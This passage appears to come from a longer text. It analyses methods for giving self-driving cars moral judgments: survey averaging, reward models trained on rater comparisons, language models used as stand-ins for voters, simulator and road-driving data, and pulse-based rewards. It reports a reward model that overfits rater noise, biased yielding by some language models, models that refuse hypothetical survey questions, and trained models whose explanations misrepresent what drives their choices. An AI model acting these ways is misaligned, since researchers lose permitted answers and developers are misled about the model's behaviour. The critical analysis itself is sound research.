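The averaging step can also produce a decision that most people oppose. Suppose three people face the brake-failure case, and for each of them the model has estimated the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course. The logistic formula in Mbrice and colleagues' reward model turns each difference into a probability that the person would choose to swerve.

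| | Utility of swerving minus staying | Probability of choosing to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| First person | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| Second person | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| Third person | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Average | −0.4 | 0.44 |

Two of the three prefer to swerve, but the average utility is negative, so the system stays on course and kills the pedestrians. The theorem about voting rules does not guarantee the majority's choice here, because it applies to the imaginary voters implied by the average of −0.4, and 60 per cent of them prefer to stay. The accuracy test would count the system's answer as correct, because its benchmark uses the average of the three probabilities, which is 0.44, and so also stays on course.

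This outcome is defensible if the numbers measure how much each person cares. Two people with slight preferences might reasonably give way to a third with a strong one, as friends do when they choose a restaurant. But the model has no direct evidence of how much anyone cares. It infers a large utility difference from consistent answers. The third person would give her usual answer 88 per cent of the time, and the other two 60 per cent. She may feel strongly, or she may be applying a simple rule that cars should never swerve, without feeling strongly about it. The other two may care a great deal but answer less consistently because they find the case hard.

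Short questionnaires make the problem worse. When a voter has given fewer answers than the model has weights, some set of weights will usually fit all her answers perfectly, and doubling those weights makes her answers even more probable. Unless the program limits the weights, their size depends partly on when it stops adjusting them. One voter could then have five times as much influence on the average as another, for reasons unrelated to either voter's morals.

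Economists have long argued about whether anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. A developer can avoid this question by putting everyone on the same scale. If each person's difference counts as +1 or −1, the average in this example is +1/3 and the car swerves. With many features, a developer could instead rescale each voter's weights to the same overall size. Either method gives people more equal influence, but it also amplifies the views of people who barely have a preference. In this example, who dies depends on the scale, and the survey answers do not determine which scale is right.

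### Minorities and strategic answers

A minority can still get less than its share of decisions when everyone's weights are on the same scale. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies the averaging step in a simplified population of a majority and a minority, where everyone in a group has the same weights. It represents each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so neither group can gain influence from a larger scale. The arrow's direction shows how much each feature matters relative to the others. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all cases if the cases are spread evenly in every direction.

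If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the averaged arrow points in the direction of

(1 − α) × majority's arrow + α × minority's arrow

The averaged arrow lies closer to the majority's arrow than to the minority's, and the minority wins a disputed case only if the case falls in the gap between the majority's arrow and the average. The share of disputes the minority wins is therefore the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30 per cent, this works out as follows.

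| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority gets almost its proportional share when the groups nearly agree, and less than half of that share when they are far apart and the outcome matters most to them. In the three-person example, by contrast, the single dissenter won because her utility was five times the size of the others'. Feffer and colleagues rule out such differences by giving every arrow the same length. Averaging can therefore give a minority too much or too little influence, depending on how the developer handles scale.

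All of this assumes that people answer honestly, but they might exaggerate if they know that their answers will program cars. Suppose the 30 per cent minority consists of cyclists, who overstate their concerns to pull the average towards themselves. The majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction, and because it is larger, it can always cancel the pull exactly. When both groups exaggerate as effectively as they can, the majority's reported arrow points about 25 degrees away from its true one, on the side away from the cyclists, and the average matches the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium, meaning any pair of reports that neither group would want to change. When a 30 per cent minority and the majority are more than about 155 degrees apart, no such equilibrium exists, and each group could keep revising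 its answers in response to the other.

Users of the Moral Machine website had little reason to answer strategically, since no company had promised to follow their answers. They also answered 13 questions about randomly generated scenes, which is a poor way to report a chosen set of weights. Strategic answers would be a more serious worry if a regulator announced that a survey would govern every car on the road. Cycling groups and motoring organisations could then tell their members how to answer. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members would not need to coordinate if they knew the current average and the sizes of the groups.

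Another option is to use the median of each weight instead of the mean. The median utility in the three-person example is +0.4, so the car swerves, and the third person could not change that by exaggerating. But in the two-group population, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everybody is honest.

Another method is random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone else. In a fleet of cars, a new draw for each crash means that two identical crashes may end differently, while a single draw lets one person's views govern the whole fleet. Feffer and colleagues doubt that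 a better formula alone will reconcile groups with conflicting values, and recommend also giving them a way to discuss the conflict.

### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice and colleagues' Ethical Decision Head also learns from comparisons, but they come from two raters instead of a million voters, and the system uses them to train a driving policy instead of to calculate a winner. The policy can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Mbrice and colleagues describe each of their 200 scenarios with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and kept the other 40 for testing.

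The experiment's reward model was trained only on comparisons made by two people from a college population, neither with formal training in Kantian or utilitarian ethics. They looked at pairs of trajectories and said which was more ethically appropriate. A rulebook separately defined the correct "utilitarian" answer to each scenario as the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, and a group of graders checked that people could apply the rules consistently.

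Other researchers build reward models from brain or pulse signals, but this one, called a Bradley–Terry model, applies the same logistic formula to the difference between two trajectories' scores. For each pair, the training penalty is

−ln P(preferred trajectory over rejected trajectory)

The penalty is 0.29 if the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 75 per cent, and 1.39 if it gives 25 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. The policy then trained for two million steps, choosing an action in one scenario at a time. Its reward was 0.3 times a hand-written safety reward plus 0.7 times the reward model's score.

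The policy scored 42.5 per cent on the 40 test scenarios, so it gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of them. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent across all 200 scenarios, but the trained policy never swerved left.

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the low score to the raters, who preferred self-sacrifice and disliked active swerving. They argue that the program learned the ethics people practise rather than the ethics philosophers define. This is plausible, because psychologists have good evidence that many people judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. A simpler explanation is that the reward model fitted the quirks of two people's answers and generalised badly.

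The pattern of errors fits the simpler explanation better. If raters had disliked active swerving, the policy should have stayed on course, but it often swerved right. Self-sacrifice does not explain the low score either, because the rulebook counts only pedestrians. A car that sacrifices its passenger to spare every pedestrian, as it would by hitting the barrier in the brake-failure case, therefore makes the utilitarian choice or one that ties with it. Raters who admired self-sacrifice should have pushed the policy towards the rulebook in such cases. A moral explanation could still work if the two sides of the road differed systematically, for example if swerving left usually looked more aggressive to the raters, but it would need evidence from the scenarios.

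The training curves also point to overfitting. The reward model's scores eventually levelled off while the policy's results on the true casualty measure kept getting worse. In the graph's caption, Mbrice and colleagues attribute this divergence to "reward model overfitting to human preference noise", but in their discussion they deny that the behaviour was an artefact of model failure. They had already cut the reward model's updates from every 10 rounds of training to every 50 because of overfitting.

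The 42.5 per cent figure measures agreement with the rulebook, so it cannot show whether the policy learned the raters' views. A policy that had learned those views perfectly would score badly if they differed from the rulebook, and so would a policy that had learned nothing. A direct test would be to ask the two raters what the car should do in the 40 test scenarios and compare their answers with the policy's. If the policy matched their answers far more often than it matched the rulebook, the claim about human ethics would have some support, at least for those two raters.

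The policy reached 90.3 per cent without human comparisons, and the researchers take this as confirmation that human preferences caused the failure. But removing a badly fitted reward model would produce the same improvement, so the result does not favour either explanation.

It is also unclear which data the 90.3 per cent refers to. No whole number of the 40 test scenarios, the 160 training scenarios or all 200 gives that percentage. The paper describes it as the peak of a training curve, so it may be an average over a batch of 2,048 practice decisions, of which 1,850 correct would give 90.3 per cent. If so, the usual comparison of 42.5 with 90.3 per cent sets a final test score against the peak of a training run. On the same kind of training curve, the policy with human feedback levelled off near 50 per cent. The gap between the two methods is therefore probably real, but the two figures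 are not a fair measure of its size.

### Language models in place of voters

Large language models, which learn from text, have revived Rzepka and Araki's idea of learning morals from what people write. One early system, Delphi, learned from 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly by educated American crowd workers, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). More recent studies have tested general-purpose models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. If a model reproduced the public's answers, a developer might consult it instead of surveying people again about each kind of crash.

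Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on up to 10,000 generated dilemmas each. For every model he estimated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had estimated for people. The distance between a model and the human average is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

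where *m* is the model's effect for each factor and *h* is the human one. Larger models were closer to people, but the distance shrank slowly. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, was about 21 per cent closer on average. At that rate, halving the distance takes a model roughly 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

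Models that reason at length before answering made judgments closer to people's than other models of the same size did, though mainly among small models. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that extended reasoning reduces the distance from people's judgments by about 30 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 per cent for one with 100 billion.

A model closer to the human average is not necessarily better. The nine human effects include preferences for executives, athletes and women, which most people rejected when they could choose equal treatment. A model that ignored social status would be further from the average than one that slightly favoured executives, even though most people say they want status ignored. Takemoto cautions that nobody has shown what a smaller distance means for the quality of real decisions, and that the human data come mostly from Western countries.

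Models also tend to exaggerate human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes earlier work by Takemoto in which models almost always made the same choice where people's choices were mixed. The human effect of age is 0.49, while a model that always spared the younger group would have an effect of 1. The exaggeration makes no difference when age is the only consideration, because the car would follow the majority either way. But when considerations conflict, a model that treats a moderate preference as absolute may let it override others that people would have weighed against it. The survey also reports that models' answers change with the language of the prompt and match human answers better in some languages than in others, so a manufacturer could get different crash policies by asking in English and in Japanese.

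The loss of disagreement is even clearer in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two of the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and to two versions that they had trained further on economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to balance that payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They ran each survey 200 times with each model. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers had to add an instruction that the research was hypothetical.

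All three models always chose to sacrifice a car's passenger to save ten pedestrians. Between 74 and 79 per cent of people made that choice, depending on whether they imagined themselves or somebody else in the car. A system trained on the models' choices would see no examples of the opposite choice, which about a quarter of people made.

The models also failed to reproduce the gap between approving of a car and wanting to own it. These were the average ratings, out of 100, for willingness to buy the car when the passengers included a family member.

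| | Car that saves the most lives | Car that protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 14 |
| Version trained on its own payoff | 20 | 0 |
| Version trained on a moral rule | 66 | 7 |

People preferred the protective car, while all three models preferred the one that might sacrifice the relatives they imagined. The payoff-trained model's answers averaged 20, but they varied so widely that almost all of them must have been 0 or 100, with about 40 runs giving 100 and 160 giving 0. The model was therefore fully willing in some runs and completely unwilling in others, whereas a person who answers 20 is reluctant.

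Lu and colleagues trained their models towards economic theories, not towards people's crash judgments. Most commercial models are trained on people's general preferences between pairs of answers, which can also change how they respond to crashes. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared four models before and after such training. All four became more inclined to save the larger group, which suggests that the raters' general preferences may already have favoured this. In the larger models, however, the explanations generally shifted towards duties and rules. A developer who read only those explanations would wrongly conclude that the training had made these models give less weight to the number of people saved.

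## Do people act as they answer, and could a car learn from what they do?

People who say a car should swerve may not swerve when they are driving. Researchers at Osnabrück University in Germany have used virtual reality to study what people do, with a headset that shows the road from the driver's seat. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people drive down a suburban street until two obstacles appeared out of a bank of fog, one in each lane. The drivers could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not stop, and the keys no longer worked in the last 15 metres or so before impact.

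The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each driver made nine decisions with four seconds to respond and nine with one second. The researchers used this setup because people's moral judgments change with the context. They think a car's ethics should therefore come from decisions that people make in the situation the car will face.

### One value for each obstacle

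The study's main model gives each obstacle a single number, its "value of life". Leaving aside any preference for one lane, the difference between two obstacles' values determines the chance that a driver spares one and hits the other. The formula is the same logistic one that Mbrice and colleagues used for their reward model. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the fitted values were 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, so the boy had about a 65 per cent chance of being spared when the two appeared together.

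Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with a more detailed one, which has a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairings, and a cruder one, which has a single number for each category, such as animals or people. They repeatedly fitted each model to nine-tenths of the decisions and used it to predict the rest.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct with 4 seconds | Correct with 1 second |
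|---|---|---|---|
| One value per pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The pairing model did worst because it was trained on only about six decisions per pairing. The researchers conclude that a one-dimensional scale can adequately capture people's decisions in these situations. But the category model was almost as accurate, even though it gives a boy and a man the same value and can use only the lanes to predict which of them a driver will hit. Most of the accuracy must come from easy decisions, such as hitting an object to spare a person. On the Moral Machine's dilemmas, a similar model predicted about 76 per cent of choices.

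The study has too little data to settle the harder comparisons. A man and a woman appeared together in only five of the four-second trials. Drivers hit the man in four of those trials, although the fitted values implied that they would spare him more often than her.

The researchers also excluded three people whose decisions contradicted the model more than half the time. This cannot have raised the model's accuracy much, since its four-second accuracy would still have been 89 per cent if it had got all their decisions wrong. But a descriptive ethical system is supposed to reflect what people think, and someone who disagrees with nearly everyone else may still have understood the task.

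### Pedestrians, a pavement and a cliff

The drivers in that experiment were never in danger themselves. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) added that possibility in a similar simulator, in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*. They analysed the decisions of 189 people, who drove at 36 km/h and had four seconds to choose a lane.

When one man stood in one lane and two men stood in the other, only seven of the 189 drivers hit the two. Drivers also spared younger people over older ones. To check that drivers weren't just avoiding the smaller figure, the researchers included a kneeling man as tall as the child, and drivers still favoured the child.

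In another set of trials, drivers could steer onto the pavement and hit one man to avoid a group in the road. Most hit him, and they did so more consistently when the group had at least three people than when it had two. The researchers had expected people to protect a pedestrian on the pavement, who had not accepted the risks of stepping into traffic.

The trials closest to the brake-failure case had between two and seven people in one lane and a cliff at the end of the other. Drivers were consistently willing to go over the cliff to save five or more people, and about half were willing even to save very few. This roughly matches the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which approval of sacrificing a passenger was low when it saved one pedestrian and strong when it saved at least five. The simulator results therefore provide no evidence that people who approve of self-sacrifice in surveys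 abandon it when driving.

It is a weak test, though, because driving off a virtual cliff doesn't hurt the driver. Some participants also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One had driven into the group instead of over the cliff because he expected only to injure them, but his choice was recorded as putting his own life first. Others dropped out because they were uncomfortable hitting virtual people. Their objection may also be a moral view, but it left no decisions for a program to learn from.

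### When answers and actions differ

Larger gaps between answers and actions appear in the classic trolley cases. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 26 experimental papers, several of which compare written answers with simulated actions. In a 2014 experiment, Patil and colleagues gave 40 people the same trolley dilemmas in writing and on a simulated track. In a 2016 paper, Francis and colleagues used the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. One group read about the case, and another stood on a virtual footbridge with a joystick and ten seconds to act. The table shows the share who chose to sacrifice one person for five.

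| Experiment | In the simulation | In writing |
|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, trolley (40 people) | 95% | 76% |
| Francis and colleagues, footbridge (40 people) | 70% | 20% |
| Francis and colleagues, repeat (62 people) | 63% | 10% |

In the first footbridge experiment, 20 per cent of readers called the push morally acceptable, but only 10 per cent said they would do it. In all three comparisons, people were more willing to sacrifice one person in the simulation than on paper. A company that trained a car on simulated actions might therefore get one that was more likely to kill one person to save several than a car trained on people's answers.

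The size of the gap between what people say and what they do varies a lot. In another footbridge study, with 107 people, 43 per cent pushed in virtual reality and 31 per cent endorsed the push in writing. The order of the tasks also matters. In Patil and colleagues' experiment, people who did the simulation first tended to give matching written answers, while some who first rejected the sacrifice in writing then made it in the simulation.

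One explanation is that people in a simulation can see the victims, so they give more weight to the outcome than to the nature of the act. A later experiment tested this by making the deaths on the track more vivid, but people did not push more often. The gap between what people say and what they do seems to be real, but nobody has explained it well yet, so it is hard to say which better reflects their morals.

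The format seems to matter less in crash dilemmas, which don't involve pushing anybody. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, gave 85 people a series of choices between two potential victims, once as text and once as a realistic road scene. Half of them wore a headset and had about four seconds to decide, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In every condition, people saved children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent. The clearest difference appeared in a second experiment, in which 93 people valued the elderly more highly in the road scene than in the text. That may be because the word "elderly" conveys only a person's age, or because the figures on screen did not look very old.

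Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure much the same thing. Their results support this for quick choices, but don't show what people would choose after several minutes' thought, because most answered within about four seconds even without a time limit. The estimates for age were also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between the headset and the ordinary screen.

Format mattered more in *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), which asked about everyday traffic. In the first experiment, 457 professional ethicists either read about a driver or watched a video clip. The researchers varied the driver's character, whether he obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. Character had a strong and consistent effect on people's judgments, but the format changed the influence of the three factors in mixed ways. Participants judged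 someone else's driving, so the experiment compares answers to text with answers to video and does not measure how they themselves drive.

### What bodily arousal predicted

Several of these experiments also recorded signs of arousal, the strength of an emotion. Arousal might help explain why people act differently from how they answer if it reliably pushed them towards one choice, but the two best-known results conflict.

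In a 2012 experiment by Navarrete and colleagues, described by Pucci and Gagliardi, 293 people faced a virtual trolley dilemma in which they could save five people by sacrificing one. Sensors measured their arousal through the electrical activity of their skin, which rises with sweating. People who had to pull a switch to save the five showed more arousal than those who had to leave it alone. Around nine in ten in each group saved the five, and those with higher arousal were less likely to do so. Patil and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with higher arousal were more willing to sacrifice the one.

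Heart rate is also not clearly linked to what people do. It rose more on Francis and colleagues' virtual footbridge than when people read about the case, and people on the footbridge also pushed more often. But in another footbridge experiment, paramedics and fire commanders were no more or less likely to push than untrained people, although they had smaller heart-rate reactions and felt less regret afterwards. In a study of 17 people, giving participants avatars that looked like them raised their arousal without detectably changing how many harmful actions they took.

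Arousal may reflect a person's role more than her choice. In an experiment, 15 people had stronger and more unpleasant feelings when they faced a crash dilemma as the driver than as the passenger of a self-driving car. They also felt more responsible as the driver. A developer who saw only the stronger reaction could not tell whether the driver judged the manoeuvre wrong or was upset at having to carry it out.

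### Decisions made in a second or two

Real emergencies often leave drivers less than four seconds to decide, and the less time they have, the harder it is to tell what they intended from what they did. In the 2017 Osnabrück experiment, some trials had an obstacle in one lane and nothing in the other. Drivers hit the obstacle, presumably by mistake, in 2.8 per cent of these trials when they had four seconds to decide and in 12 per cent when they had one second.

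Slips like these distort the value-of-life scale. Suppose a driver always means to spare a child over a dog, but presses the wrong key at the rates above. With four seconds, the model would place the child ln(0.972/0.028), or about 3.5, above the dog. With one second, the difference would be ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0. The difference shrinks by almost half, even though the driver cares about the child as much as before. In the experiment, the whole range of fitted values shrank by half under time pressure, so slips could account for most of the change.

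Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving-simulator study in which 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, 43 per cent hit the one. When they could avoid everyone, only 62.5 per cent did. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked less to the left and right in the critical moments, so many may not have noticed that they had a safe route. A program that learned from these drivers would hit five people more than a third of the time when it could have hit nobody.

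In a simulated mountain-road dilemma with 60 participants, people sacrificed themselves more often when they had five seconds to decide than when they had 30. Hurried decisions are therefore not always selfish panic, though they still shouldn't be treated as considered views.

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary that takes its title from the Osnabrück study, Keeling (2017) argues that snap decisions are a poor guide for programmers. People cannot think critically in the last moments before a crash, but programmers can take as long as they need. Keeling sees no reason for them to copy decisions that a driver would make better with more time, and suggests starting from one of the best moral theories instead.

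Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) reply in *Response* that people agreed with one another to a surprising degree when they had four seconds, which does not look like a breakdown of critical thinking. They also deny wanting cars to copy people unreflectively. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and a theory may not supply the numbers a planner needs. People's behaviour could supply starting values, which engineers would then adjust to fit the law. For example, an engineer could give the boy and the man the same value in the value-of-life model to comply with the German ban on distinguishing people by age.

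The reply answers part of Keeling's objection. People's agreement shows that their decisions were not random, but people can agree on a decision they would all reject on reflection. The 2019 experiment also weakens the case for collecting simulated behaviour. If drivers choose much as they answer, a company can get the same data more cheaply from a questionnaire, as Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledge. If they choose differently, the company needs a reason to trust their actions over their answers, and the slips count against doing so.

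### Learning from drivers on the road

Real driving has the consequences that simulators lack, and there is far more of it to learn from. In imitation learning, each training example pairs a scene with what the human driver did next. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the training penalty is

−ln P(what the driver did)

Over many similar scenes, the average penalty is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often drivers took each action. The policy has no separate measure of whether the drivers were right.

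Suppose drivers stop for 60 per cent of pedestrians in business clothes and 40 per cent of those in worn clothes, at crossings that are otherwise identical. A driving policy trained on their behaviour, with clothing among its inputs, will learn those two rates. If the car always takes the more probable action, it will stop for everyone in business clothes and nobody in worn clothes, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes one of 100. If drivers had stopped for 80 and 60 per cent instead, the same car would stop for everyone. Either outcome could arise without anyone at the company deciding how much each pedestrian's safety should count.

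The figures above are invented, but real drivers do discriminate. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) describes a study at the University of Texas at Austin, led by the engineer Chandra Bhat. His team recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two intersections, and students coded over 3,000 encounters between drivers and pedestrians. Drivers were less likely to yield to men, to people with darker skin and to people who appeared to be homeless. Some of these groups also crossed against the signal more often, but the differences by skin tone and apparent homelessness remained after the researchers allowed for that. Bhat says that a driverless car trained on the footage would yield less to the same people. His team did not test this prediction by training one, but a car that learns by imitating drivers would copy their bias unless engineers corrected for it.

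*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested general-purpose AI models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions because of their apparent common sense. It did not test any vehicles, although the car site AutoSpies reproduced its abstract under the headline *UK Study Claims Autonomous Vehicles Consider Race, Age, Disabilities And Gender*. The study was probably the basis for an earlier AutoSpies item, from September 2026, about the difficulty of stopping self-driving cars from repeating drivers' mistakes at crossings.

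For the text models, the researchers had an AI model describe photographs of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and kept 3,157 descriptions after checking them by hand. They then added a detail about the pedestrian, such as sex, religion or disability, left everything else unchanged, and compared how often each model chose to stop. Three of the four models nearly always stopped. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians when the description did not mention sex, but for only 61 per cent of those described as female. It stopped for 10 per cent of those described as "paralysed". This looks like discrimination, but it could also be that the model treated a paralysed person as not about to walk into the road.

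The same test does not work for models that take images as input, because no two photographs differ only in the pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues instead selected photographs that a model had classified as showing a pedestrian who meant to cross and for whose safety the car had to stop. They then asked the model separately whether the car should stop. One model, Qwen-2.5-VL, answered yes for 7 per cent of the pedestrians it classified as having fair skin and for none of those with the darkest skin. A model that fails to stop for more than 90 per cent of the people it has classified as requiring a stop is unfit to drive, so its differences between groups are weak evidence about any system that a company would put on the road.

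The study also doesn't show that the models got their biases from drivers. Qwen-3 stopped less for women, whereas the related image-reading model stopped more for women, as the drivers in Austin did. Yoldas and colleagues accept that the biases vary from model to model and may not match people's. On average, the models stopped more often when they had no information about who the pedestrian was, so the researchers suggest filtering that information out. This would take care, since the program that described the scenes had mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being prompted to.

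Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo's once deferential cars had begun bending traffic laws and driving more assertively around pedestrians. This does not prove that the cars learned by imitating people, because engineers could produce the same change by raising the reward for making progress.

Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* describes a Belgian test in which Tesla's driver-assistance system broke the speed limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. Copying speeding drivers could explain the speeding, but so could an error about the limit, since the car displayed the wrong one in 90 per cent of those zones.

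A company can remove speeding drivers from its training data, or keep only drivers it considers careful. It then has to decide what counts as careful, so it still makes the moral choice that imitation seemed to avoid. The recordings would also contain very few cases like the brake failure, so the policy would have to extrapolate from ordinary driving.

Ordinary driving does contain plenty of small decisions about risk, such as how much room to give a cyclist. In the earlier overtaking example, a planner passes close to the cyclist if the weight on total risk, *w*, is above 0.6. Human drivers may also pass close because they are late for work or haven't seen the cyclist. So even if most recorded drivers pass close, a developer can't safely infer that people put *w* above 0.6. The recordings look the same whatever the reason, and a policy trained on them learns to pass close.

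## Can emotional responses be measured and used to train a car?

A driver's pulse and the sweat on her fingers may show whether she is relaxed or frightened when she passes close to a cyclist, which can't be learned from her steering. Some engineers therefore want to train cars on emotional-response data, which they can collect throughout a drive without interrupting anyone to ask questions. They have already used such data to train simulated cars to avoid collisions, but this is easier than teaching a car which of two people to put at risk.

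### What the sensors record

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its arousal and its valence (whether it is pleasant or unpleasant). Terror in a skidding car and joy at winning a lottery are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Blame involves more than arousal and valence, because a person blames someone for something. A passenger could be equally upset whether she blamed the car, the pedestrians who crossed on red, or nobody.

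Researchers measure skin conductance by attaching two electrodes to a person's fingers and recording how easily a tiny current passes between them. Sweat makes it pass more easily, and the body's "fight or flight" system controls the sweat glands. According to *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, many studies have found that skin conductance rises with arousal, whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, and follows arousal more closely than heart rate does. In the experiment reported in *Facial thermal variations*, pleasant and unpleasant pictures raised people's skin conductance by similar amounts, and both raised it more than neutral pictures did. Attention and mental effort also affect the signal, according to *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity*, so a passenger's reading could rise because she was horrified,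 delighted or concentrating.

A pulse sensor shines light into a fingertip and measures how blood volume changes with each heartbeat. When a person is startled or afraid, her body diverts blood from her fingers to her muscles and vital organs, so each pulse wave becomes smaller. The timing of the waves gives her heart rate, which may add a little information about valence. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, people's hearts slowed when they felt more negative and sped up when they felt more positive. Heart rate seems less useful for telling moral views apart. In *Interoceptive Brain Processing Influences Moral Decision Making*, the 25 people analyzed had much the same heart rate whether they made utilitarian or duty-based decisions.

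Near-infrared brain imaging uses a headband that shines light of two wavelengths through the forehead and measures how much comes back. Blood with oxygen absorbs the two wavelengths differently from blood without it, so the device can estimate changes in the amount of each. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, but this takes several seconds. The signal can show that the front of a passenger's brain is working harder, but not what she has concluded.

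Electroencephalography (EEG) is much faster. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltages that many brain cells produce when they are active together. Background activity usually hides the response to a single event, so researchers average many repetitions. The P3, a well-known response, is a positive peak roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event. It tends to be larger when the event is rare, unexpected or demanding, so it is a better sign of surprise than of disapproval.

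Sensors may also barely register some strong moral feelings. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* explains that the fight-or-flight system responds mainly to emotions that prepare a person to act at once, such as fear and anger. The system that calms the body predominates in emotions that don't prompt action, such as sadness. A skin sensor could therefore react more to a near miss than to a death the passenger can only mourn.

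Suppose that in the brake-failure case, someone watches the car hit the barrier. She thinks it did the right thing, but the passenger's death shocks her and her skin conductance jumps. A developer who treated the jump as a penalty would teach the car to avoid the manoeuvre she approved of.

### Learning from a driver's pulse

*Visceral Machines*, by the Microsoft researchers McDuff and Kapoor (2018), was an early attempt to train a car on bodily signals. They wanted to solve a problem in reinforcement learning. If a car loses points only when it crashes, it has to crash many times before it learns which earlier actions were dangerous. A driver's body often reacts before a crash. In one of their recordings, the pulse wave began to shrink before the car hit a wall.

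Their method had four steps:

1. Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes finding their way through a simulated maze of walls and ramps, while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse.
2. The researchers measured the height of each pulse wave and rescaled it from 0 to 1. A lower number meant more stress.
3. They trained a neural network to predict this number from the view through the windscreen. It learned from the first three-quarters of each drive and was tested on the rest.
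4. They added the network's predictions to the reward of a simulated car that was learning by trial and error. The car needed no further contact with the drivers.

The network's typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver, and random guesses did much worse. It generally predicted more stress close to walls and in tight turns. The car's total reward was

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*p*

where *r* is the reward for the task, such as driving fast, *p* is the predicted pulse height and λ is the weight on the task. Suppose that speeding along close to a wall has a task reward of 0.9 and a predicted pulse height of 0.3, while driving slowly in the open has 0.4 and 0.8. With λ at 1, only the task counts, and the car prefers to speed by 0.9 to 0.4. With λ at 0.25, it prefers to drive slowly by 0.70 to 0.45. The two are equal when λ is one half. An engineer has to choose λ, like the weight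 *w* in the overtaking example.

McDuff and Kapoor tested the method on three tasks, which were keeping up speed, travelling far from the starting point and reaching a goal. Over ten training runs, cars with a mixed reward on average learned faster and drove longer before crashing than cars with the task reward alone. Values of λ around 0.25 worked best. A car that learned from the predicted pulse alone hardly moved, because staying still was the calmest option in the maze.

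To check whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall, the researchers replaced its prediction with a formula based on the exact distance. The car did worse on the speed task, so the pulse data must have added something beyond that formula. But the formula did not include speed, which made it a weak comparison. A reward that an engineer had designed around both speed and distance might have worked as well as the one based on pulse data.

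The main results came from a network trained on only one of the drivers, a 31-year-old man whose pulse it predicted less accurately than any other driver's. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results from the others. Still, a company that trained a fleet this way would have to decide whose responses to use.

They cautiously describe the signal as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal. That was enough in the maze, where the frightening manoeuvres were also the most likely to end in a crash. In the brake-failure case, both manoeuvres end in a frightening crash, so the network would have to predict which one would frighten the driver less, but it had learned from a maze with no pedestrians.

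### A brain response to sudden braking

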